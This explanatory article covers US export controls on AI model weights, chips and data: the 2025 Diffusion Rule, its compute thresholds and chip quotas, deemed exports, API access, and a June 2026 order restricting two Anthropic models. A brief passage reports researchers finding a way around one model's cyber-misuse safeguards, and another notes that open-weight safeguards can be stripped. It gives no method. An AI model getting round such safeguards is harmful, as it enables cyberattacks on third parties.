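# Export controls on AI model weights and their dependence on controls on chips and data

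## What are model weights, chips and data, and what does it mean to control their export?

Export controls are laws that restrict what people and companies may send to other countries. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to goods with both civil and military uses, such as machine tools and encryption software. Since October 2022, the United States has also applied them to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some newer measures cover the AI model itself: a US rule of January 2025, a US order of June 2026 on two models from the developer Anthropic, and a draft that China published in October 2026. Such a model is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Whether a government can control weights without also controlling chips and data depends first on how the three are related.

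### How code, data and chips produce weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of dual-use goods, meaning those with civil and military uses. Its January 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, describes the steps in developing a model. Developers first design the model's architecture, the arrangement of its mathematical operations, and write it as code. At this stage the program's output is close to nonsense, whatever the input.

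Training then runs data through the model. For a language model, the data is mostly text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and the basic task is to predict the next token. After each batch of text, an optimization algorithm measures the error, calculates how much each weight contributed to it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. After many rounds, the weights hold what the model has learned.

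A common rule of thumb estimates training compute, the total number of operations in a training run, as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. If a model uses only part of its weights for each token, only that part counts. A model that uses all of its one trillion weights and learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would take roughly 290 days to perform them.

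Training a model takes great effort, but the resulting weights fit in a small file. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit connection in under fifteen minutes. Anyone who copies the file gets the result of the training run without paying for it. The code matters less because, as the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned in its 2025 rule, architectures and supporting code are often already public, or easier to reverse-engineer than a new set of weights is to train.

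### Why the three differ as things to control

Chips are the easiest of the three to police because they are physical objects, each in only one place at a time, and few firms can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates them. Regulators can also count them. A US rule of November 2026 requires a license when a data center gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts that amount at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, rates just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 of them.

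Export controls on chips have gaps, even though chips can be counted. In 2025, BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in places where no license was required. Customers can also use chips on another continent over the network without the chips being moved, a gap that the November 2026 rule is meant to close.

Unlike chips, weights can be copied without giving up the original, so there is no stock to run down and no quantity to cap. A government can punish whoever sent the file, but it can't get the file back or stop the recipient from making more copies. It can, however, act before the first copy gets out. As long as a developer keeps its weights closed, they sit on a limited number of servers under one company's control, and a rule can bind that company.

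Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and how many depends on the use. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading a one-terabyte model takes at least thirteen. A small group could get that many, but serving millions of users or running large teams of AI agents takes thousands.

Data is the hardest of the three to control. The text that trains a language model comes from web pages, books, code repositories and licensed archives in many countries, and much of it is public. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes published information and software from US export controls, with exceptions for some encryption software and firearms files. A narrower control on particular collections looks more feasible. BIS's example of a dangerous model in 2025 was one trained on data about chemical compounds or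 biological sequences, and a specialized collection of that sort may have a single owner.

These differences help explain why US controls on AI have applied mainly to hardware. The law-review note *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) argues that many controls on AI software would not work, and that agencies have held back from them for that reason. The agencies' motive is hard to check, but they have clearly held back, since the few software controls Cremean found were narrow and covered only closed-weight models in niche uses.

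### How a US export license works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the statute behind US controls on dual-use goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites it as the legal basis for its principal powers in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The State Department controls weapons under a different law, and the Treasury runs sanctions against particular countries and people. Under ECRA, BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has an export control classification number (ECCN).

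The code's first digit gives a broad category, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. Its letter gives the kind of item, with A for equipment, D for software and E for technology, which here means know-how. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090. The January 2025 rule put closed model weights under a new code, 4E091, and so classed them as technology.

An item on the list does not always need a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* tells exporters to determine what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Most entries give reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a chart shows which countries require a license for each reason. Some entries state the destinations directly. License exceptions exempt certain transactions, and an item on no list is labeled EAR99 and usually needs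 no license. Most US commercial exports need no license, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commodity Jurisdiction* guidance.

Whether a seller needs a license to export AI chips can depend on who owns the buyer and who uses the chips remotely, as well as on the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, names Thailand among five countries with a high risk of diversion, so a California company needs a license to sell a server full of AI chips to a buyer there. It doesn't need one if the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States and someone files the necessary reports. Even then, the seller needs a license if it knows that the server will go into a data center that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

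Controls on end users reach well beyond the most sensitive goods. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that need special permission to receive US items. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), another law firm's survey, reports that the chip-design software company Cadence sold to a Chinese customer that BIS identified as an alias of a listed military university. Cadence pleaded guilty, and its penalties and forfeitures totaled $140 million. The exports included software, so the regulations can be enforced on items that can be sent as files, at least when a company sells them to a customer it can identify.

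When a transaction needs a license, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides under a published review policy. The policy may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips stayed on the control list and still required a license, but the practical effect of the control changed considerably.

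Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is called a deemed export. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, and letting the person inspect the material can be enough to count as a release. AI laboratories employ many foreign nationals, so a rule that classes weights as technology and makes no exception for deemed exports could require a license for a foreign engineer in San Francisco to do their job.

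The other is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to certain things that foreigners make abroad with US technology. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software that two of its German subsidiaries had produced for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The goods fell under US law because the plants used equipment that was itself a product of US technology. The January 2025 rule applied the same logic to weights that anyone trained abroad on US-controlled chips.

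In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to certain destinations. Its stated aim was to keep foreign military and intelligence services from building advanced AI. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the technical thresholds, added destinations, and required licenses worldwide for companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. In 2024, BIS created a faster route for exports to vetted data centers abroad, and in December its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more foreign-made goods. None of these rules created a control-list entry for the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

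The current rules use a different term for AI. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI and that agencies need not rewrite older regulations. The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the November 2026 rule are therefore AI chips. Usage is still mixed, as Giella (2026) reported in December in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, which is not what the rule is about.

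### Downloading a model and using it through an interface

People outside a laboratory can access a model in two ways. With an open-weight model, they download the file and can then run it offline, train it further on their own data and strip out its safeguards without the developer knowing. With a closed model, they use either a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The user's text goes to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and only the answer comes back. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them and close the user's account.

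Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), an export is ordinarily a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. This includes sending model weights to someone who downloads them from abroad. An API call sends an answer abroad but not the weights, so a control on weights alone doesn't restrict most foreign use of a closed model. It also doesn't stop a competitor from collecting the answers to train its own model, a practice known as distillation.

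### Three senses of separation

Weight controls may be independent of controls on chips and data in one sense (legal, practical or definitional) but not in another.

Legal separation means that a government can control weights under their own rule. Encryption software, for example, has its own entry on the US control list, 5D002, separate from the entry for encryption hardware. BIS never enforced the January 2025 rule, and in November 2026 it deleted the weight entry, 4E091, while keeping and tightening the chip entries. This shows that chip controls can exist in law without a weight control, but it doesn't settle whether a weight control could survive alone.

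Practical separation means that the rule achieves its purpose even if chips and data stay uncontrolled. Suppose a government forbids a developer to send its weights to a foreign laboratory that owns a cluster of 100,000 modern chips. The laboratory may be able to train a comparable model within months, in which case the ban would only delay it. ECRA makes this partly a legal matter. As Cremean sets out, for technologies that the government identifies as emerging or foundational, the statute requires it to consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect development in the United States, and how well the control would limit the technology's spread.

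Definitional separation concerns the wording of the rule. Whether a control on "the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations" applies depends on how much computation the chips performed and, by the rule of thumb above, indirectly on how much data was used. Nobody can tell from the weights file alone whether the rule covers it. A control on "the weights of any model that passes a given test of skill in designing pathogens" refers to neither chips nor data, but someone has to write the test, run it, and replace it when it goes out of date.

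## How did the 2025 US rule tie model weights to chips?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before President Biden left office. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. It extended the license requirement for advanced AI chips from some countries to the whole world and created control-list entry 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The chip and weight provisions refer to each other at several points, and some of the weight provisions would have had no legal effect without the chip entries.

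### What entry 4E091 covered

In a one-line entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. It defined parameters as any value that a model learns in training. The entry does not refer to what the model can do. BIS reasoned that training compute was a fair proxy for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. A later section discusses how good a proxy it is.

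Most of the detail is in the notes on how to count operations. BIS adopted the rule of thumb from the previous section and explained its factor of six. For each weight, a data point requires a multiplication and an addition on the way through the network, then four more operations to work out the correction. The count includes fine-tuning, meaning further training after the main run, but not collecting and cleaning the data.

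Another note covers training data written by other models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8×10^25 operations, which is under the limit, and more than a tenth of those operations use unpublished text from a single closed model. The total then also includes the operations used to train the closed model and to generate the text. If training the closed model took 5×10^25 operations, the new model's total is at least 1.3×10^26 and the entry covers it. The note kept developers from avoiding the limit by training a small model on a large one's output. A company that buys such text from someone else may have no way of knowing how much compute went into the model that wrote it, and BIS did not explain what such a company should do.

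### Who could receive controlled weights

The rule required a license to send 4E091 weights to any destination, including allies. BIS waived most of this requirement for 18 partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and ten of the 27 members of the European Union. BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the United States and the 18 partners.

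The rule treated weights much more strictly than chips. A company in India or Poland, neither of which was a partner, could apply for chips under a presumption of approval until its country had used up a quota, but it faced a presumption of denial for weights from the first application. BIS argued that a single diverted copy of a model's weights could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model can do.

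BIS created License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) for partners, with eligibility depending mainly on where the recipient was headquartered. A US cloud company could have moved controlled weights to its own data center in Brazil without a license, but a Brazilian company would have needed one to receive the same weights in Frankfurt. No company could use the exception to send weights to Macau or to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS also exempted deemed exports to permanent employees of US and partner-country companies, so a laboratory in San Francisco would not have needed a license to give such employees access to weights if they were foreign engineers.

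The exception came with security conditions on the place of storage, most of them due by January 2026:

- An accredited outside assessor had to confirm each year that the data center met a set of federal security standards at the level the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems.
- The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either roving guards at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
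- The weights had to sit on devices that no other organization used.
- The operator had to vet anyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country.

The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface to the weights. Any interface fast enough to leak the whole model within six months could offer only a narrow, reviewed API. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. Almost any modern network connection is faster, so in practice the condition would have put nearly every route to the weights behind an API.

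### What the rule left free

4E091 did not cover published weights, regardless of their training compute. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, and judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the moment. The control list also let users train a published model further without bringing it under control, using up to 2.5×10^25 additional operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was greater. BIS gave a smaller figure of 2×10^25 in the preamble, the explanatory text before the rule, but exporters would have had to follow the list.

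Closed models weaker than the best open model were also exempt, so the limit could rise above 10^26 operations. The limit depended on how many operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most capable open model on a range of common benchmarks. If the answer was 3×10^26, the entry did not cover a closed model trained with 2×10^26 operations. BIS added that the number should not fall as training methods improved, so that developers could rely on an exclusion once they had it. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance or ask BIS to do it. The open model could come from any country, so a Chinese laboratory could have raised the US limit by publishing a strong enough one.

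BIS placed no new restriction on using models through an API or an application. It wanted to control where the weights and large chip clusters were located while letting customers around the world keep using the models. A bank in Mumbai could therefore still query a controlled model in Virginia, even though it would probably not have received a license to run the same model on its own servers.

### How US jurisdiction followed the chips abroad

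The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained outside the United States, based on the chips used to train them. A new foreign direct product rule applied when weights met the definition in 4E091 and came from a foreign "plant", or a major component of one, that was itself subject to US export rules and listed in the entries for advanced chips and computers. This wording comes from controls on factories, and BIS treated a data center as the plant, its chips and servers as the major components, and the weights as the product.

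The 2025 rule would have covered a French developer that trained a model in France on Nvidia H100 chips. The Taiwanese factory that makes the chips uses equipment derived from US technology, so an existing rule could make the chips subject to US jurisdiction. The 2025 rule would then have extended that jurisdiction to the weights because they were produced using those chips.

The step from factory to chips depended on another change BIS made in the same document. Until then, the foreign direct product rule for chips had applied only to shipments to certain groups of countries, which did not include France. BIS replaced that list with the word "worldwide". Without the change, chips that went straight from Taiwan to France might have stayed outside US jurisdiction, and so might the French weights.

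The French developer could still have sent its weights to a German company without a license under the partner exception, if the storage was secure enough. It would have needed a US license to send them to an Indian company, and should have expected a refusal. Fine-tuning the model on another kind of chip would not have changed its status. Legally, the rule covered foreign-made weights only if they were trained on chips under US jurisdiction, so a developer that used other chips from the start would have had no obligations to BIS for weights it made and kept abroad.

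### The warning to cloud providers

Renting chips remotely posed a separate problem. Suppose a Chinese company's US subsidiary hires a cloud provider in Virginia to train a model. No chip leaves the country, and giving the finished weights to the subsidiary may not be an export. The subsidiary can then send them to its parent in a few minutes.

BIS added a "red flag", a warning sign that exporters are supposed to investigate, to its know-your-customer guidance. It applied to anyone who supplied computing services to help train a 4E091 model for a customer headquartered outside the United States and the partner countries. The provider was to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding a violation if the weights were later exported without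 a license.

National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes the weight entry as, in effect, a restriction on cloud services for Chinese AI developers. Exporters had understood the earlier chip controls not to cover rented computing, and on this reading the entry closed that gap. This fairly describes how a cautious provider would have behaved, but it somewhat overstates the rule, which directed providers to ask questions and did not forbid the service.

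The conditions for buying chips contained firmer prohibitions. A company in a partner country that wanted chips under the license exception had to certify that it would not rent them out to train 4E091 models for customers based outside the partner group. "Validated end users", data center companies that BIS had approved in advance to receive chips in bulk, could not train such a model in a non-partner country, or for a customer based in one, without permission. The definition of controlled weights therefore also limited what people could do with chips. If BIS had repealed 4E091 and kept everything else, these conditions would have referred to an entry that no longer existed.

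### What the chip limits allowed

BIS also limited how many chips could go to countries that were neither partners nor under embargo. It measured them in total processing performance (TPP), and an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. A single company could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year in small orders without a license. Beyond that, exporters could apply for licenses until the country reached a total allocation of 790 million TPP across 2025 to 2027. A "national validated end user", a company approved for one particular country, had its own larger allocation, which grew from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027.

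BIS sized the allocations for validated companies to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need. It did not give this as the basis for the 790 million figure.

We can convert these quantities into training time. In 16-bit arithmetic, each unit of TPP equals 62.5 billion operations a second at peak. Chips fall well short of that peak during training because they spend time moving data and waiting. If they achieve 40 percent of it, each unit delivers 25 billion operations a second, and 10^26 operations take 4×10^15 seconds divided by the total TPP.

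| Limit | TPP | H100 chips | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, one company, one year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 | 59 days |
| Validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 | 73 days |
| Validated company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | about 320,000 | 9 days |

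The small-order limit fits the weight threshold well. A company that bought 1,700 chips once would need nearly five years to train a model that 4E091 covered. The allowance renewed each year, so a company that bought the full amount every January could finish in a little over two and a half years, but frontier models would have advanced by then.

The country allocation doesn't fit in the same way, because a government or company that gathered all 50,000 chips into one cluster could have trained a 4E091 model in two months. BIS described the allocation as enough to develop any model "short of the frontier", so it evidently expected the frontier to move well past 10^26 operations. The figures for validated companies support this reading, since by 2027 one such company could have performed about 10^27 operations in three months, ten times the threshold for weights.

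BIS set the chip limits by where it expected the frontier to go, while the weight limit began at a fixed number and would rise only if open models improved. A non-partner country could therefore have had enough chips to train a model that the weight entry still covered. BIS addressed this for validated companies by banning them from training such models without permission. It placed no general ban of that kind on chips licensed under the country allocation, though it could have attached conditions to individual licenses. The rule on foreign-made weights would have covered models trained on those chips. A developer in India, for example, could have trained such a model on the country's allocation and used it, but would have needed a US license to send the weights abroad or give them to another Indian company.

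The training times in the table are rough. An H100 performs twice as many operations a second with 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the times. A country could also have had more than 50,000 chips, because BIS did not count chips exported before 2025 or sent to validated companies, and was prepared to double the allocation for governments that promised to protect the chips. These factors all make 10^26 easier to reach, so the gap between the two limits was, if anything, wider than the table suggests.

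### Why BIS controlled both

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the two controls as parts of one strategy. Training an advanced model requires large clusters of chips, and the weights are the product of that training. A government that restricted only chips would leave a rival free to obtain the weights. In arguing for the control on weights, BIS assumed that the chip controls would hold. It reasoned that a foreign military might copy a model's architecture and code but could not train its own weights without thousands of advanced chips, so denying it the existing weights would make a real difference. This argument is much weaker against a rival that already has the chips.

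BIS also treated weights as sensitive in themselves because safeguards were easy to strip out and because it saw some risk of theft wherever the weights were stored, including in allied countries. It set the limit at 10^26 because weaker models were already on servers around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have been pointless.

BIS still wanted to allow some clusters and model weights abroad. It thought US developers might need them there to serve foreign customers well, and it considered US leadership in AI a security interest in itself. Releasing each generation of models in stages would also give officials time to learn what the models could do before the weights spread. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS described its aim as a "trusted technology ecosystem".

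### Industry's objections

When the Trump administration withdrew the rule, BIS cited complaints from industry. The law firm O'Melveny lists these as suppressed innovation, worse access to foreign markets, and damage to US diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. BIS had already addressed much of this in its January 2025 text. On innovation, it pointed out that the controls did not apply to most AI technology, including open models and access through an API. On market access, it gave partner countries a license exception and allowed small orders to other countries with a notification or certification. On diplomacy, it offered to double a country's allocation in return for assurances.

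The answer on diplomacy looks the weakest, because a doubled quota still limits what a country can buy, and the partner list split the European Union, leaving 17 members on the less favored side. The complaint about markets also has some merit, since a chip seller could not expand in a country that had reached its allocation unless the buyer obtained validated status.

Both complaints concern chips more than weights. Few companies had a closed model trained with close to 10^26 operations in early 2025, and those that did could still sell access to it almost anywhere. The entry on weights would have hurt mainly customers in non-partner countries who wanted to run a frontier model on their own servers, such as a bank or ministry that could not send its data abroad. Developers hoping to sell to them would also have lost that business.

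### The rule's withdrawal and what remains

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to apply it, and that the department promised a formal notice and a replacement. The instruction covered the whole rule, including 4E091. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists three documents on chips that BIS issued at the same time: a policy statement on their use in training AI models, advice on preventing their diversion, and guidance on advanced chips from China. The older chip controls stayed in force, according to another National Law Review article, but no older entry covered weights.

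The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule 18 months later, on November 19, 2026, in a rule that mainly tightened chip controls. The new rule withdrew the worldwide license requirement for chips and the Diffusion Rule's other regulatory changes. It amended every part of the regulations where the Diffusion Rule had placed a provision on weights, from the cloud warning to the control list. BIS did not replace 4E091 with another entry for weights. It instead addressed remote training through chip controls, using the license requirement for data centers described in the previous section.

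No entry on the US control list now specifically covers the weights of frontier models. Unpublished weights still count as technology under the export regulations, and the general prohibitions still apply to them. A developer needs a license to send them to an embargoed country such as North Korea, to a company on the Entity List, or to anyone it knows will use them in a weapons program. The control list does not require a license to send them to an ordinary commercial customer in most of the world. BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a license for particular items, without writing a general rule. The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models was issued while 4E091 was in the regulations but not enforced.

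## Which acts count as exporting a model?

A developer can bring its model within a foreigner's reach by sending the weights abroad, storing them in a foreign data center, letting a foreign employee handle them, or letting a foreign customer use the model through an API. Until 2026, US practice treated all of these except API access as exports. In June 2026 the Commerce Department departed from this practice by ordering Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. Posting weights online for anyone to download falls under separate rules, which a later section covers.

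### Sending weights abroad or storing them there

Sending a weights file to someone in another country, on a drive or over a network, is the clearest case of exporting a model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export control law because they are the technology itself. But most such exports needed no license before June 2026 because BIS was not enforcing entry 4E091.

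A company that moves weights to its own server in another country also exports them, even if nobody else receives a copy. Export Law Blog made this point about controlled technology generally in the early years of cloud computing. The regulations now exempt some encrypted data. According to a guide by the Japanese company TIMEWELL, the encryption must meet a federal standard and the owner must not deliberately store the data in a country under a US arms embargo. So a developer could probably keep an encrypted backup in Ireland. The exemption would help much less with a data center that runs the model, because the chips there must work on decrypted weights.

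BIS can also restrict the movement of weights through a chip license. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that, under BIS's January 2026 policy on chips for China, if a buyer wants to rent out the chips, the license applicant must verify that weights trained on them will not go to end users not listed in the license unless BIS authorizes it. This condition applies whether or not weights are on a control list, but it exists only because the chips need a license.

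### Letting a foreign employee handle the weights

A foreign engineer who opens a weights file in San Francisco has probably received a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a legal essay on the June order, accepts this conclusion for employees who work directly with weights but rejects it for customers. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign under the regulations. The question rarely mattered before 2026 because most foreign employees could receive the weights without a license.

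In *Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports*, an opinion dated January 11, 2011, the Bureau of Industry and Security considered foreign staff at cloud companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) reports that a cloud provider did not need deemed export licenses for the foreign administrators who maintained its systems. The provider was generally not the exporter of data that customers stored on those systems. Another law firm, Nixon Peabody (2011), noted that this left customers responsible for compliance. An AI laboratory could hardly apply the opinion to its own weights, since it owns them and decides who sees them. A cloud company that only hosts another firm's model would have a stronger case for relying on the opinion.

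### Giving a foreign user access through an API

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) first addressed remote use in an opinion of January 13, 2009, after a company asked whether the export rules applied to customers who rented computing power over the internet. BIS answered that they did not, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. It would still need a license if it knew that its service would directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or help certain countries build missiles.

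The company in that case rented out machines and could not see what its customers ran on them. A chatbot user, by contrast, sends a question, and the provider's own software produces the answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) deals with a case closer to the chatbot, an online store whose customers use programs on the seller's server without downloading them. BIS found no export of software, even when a foreign government used a restricted encryption program this way. DeButts (2014) wrote that the opinion "completes the picture" for companies selling software as an online service.

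One reservation in the 2014 opinion helps the government. BIS wrote that there "may be export of technology in this context", without saying what the technology might be. Because BIS classed closed weights as technology in 2025, a government lawyer could argue that the opinion leaves the question of AI models open. BIS had also warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. Still, all three opinions remained on its website in June 2026, and companies had relied on them for years.

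### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the company received an is-informed letter, which imposes a license requirement on a single company, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg report, the letter required the company to obtain an individual license before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model. This included foreigners living in the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the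 restriction was necessary.

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the finding as narrow and the exposed capability as widely available in other models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global's report on the hearing (2026), he said that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible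 for such assessments.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Within hours it switched off both models for all users worldwide, including Americans, whom it could in principle have kept serving. Its other models stayed available.

Many people also used the models through software that their employers had connected to Anthropic's API. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned these employers that they might be making deemed exports themselves if a foreign employee's requests reached a controlled model, even indirectly. A US bank with a Fable 5 tool for its staff might therefore have needed to check the immigration status of everyone who used it. Under the 2009 opinion, a company selling computing power did not have to make this check.

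### The exemption of June 26 and the lifting on June 30

On June 26, Lutnick removed the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 institutions were approved, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained under the original order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

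The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In the meantime, the company trained a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic also promised officials broader early access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

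### The two legal grounds

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a license for any item under its jurisdiction if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

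The military-intelligence provision fits the order badly. Mayer Brown concedes that a model with strong hacking abilities would plausibly interest foreign intelligence services, but the order also covered people with no connection to those services. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department had fairly regularly used is-informed letters for chip exports to China, typically to restrict dealings with specific customers. The June is-informed letter applied to all foreign nationals worldwide.

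The provision on emerging technologies has no such geographic limit, but it raises a procedural question. In a letter of June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before it identified the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not require one. Kessler may be right about the letters, but that doesn't settle whether section 4817 required a review before the department could use its powers over emerging technologies.

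### Is a model "technology"?

The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Blueprints for a machine tool qualify because a manufacturer needs them to build it. Mayer Brown objects that Lutnick did not identify any controlled item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The regulations' definition of technology does mention "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, so it can't have been chosen with today's systems in mind.

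This objection is weaker against weights than against the model as a service. Running the program requires the weights, so it is natural to call them information necessary for its use. BIS had already classed them that way in 4E091. But API customers never receive the weights, so the government would still have to explain what technology those customers did receive.

Rozenshtein suggests that the export might be the model's replies. If a reply contains information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, the reply could itself be technology, and the user has plainly received it. This theory would support requiring a license for dangerous replies but not for help with a tax form. Rozenshtein argues that to ban all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block dangerous replies, which was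 what the two sides disputed. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's letter named the models but did not mention individual replies.

The same essay proposes that Anthropic could have invoked the exemption for software already widely available to the public. This argument seems weak, because hundreds of millions of people could send requests to Anthropic's models but none of them could download the weights. If letting people use a model over the internet does not count as releasing it, it does not count as publishing it either.

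### Is access a "release"?

To treat a foreigner's use of a model inside the United States as an export, the government must show a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. A Fable 5 user sees only the text the model produces, not its weights, architecture or source code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that treating this exchange as a release is "a considerable stretch". For a user abroad, the government could rely on the ordinary meaning of export, but only the model's reply leaves the country.

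The government's best response is that heavy use of an API transfers some of what the weights contain through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of distillation.

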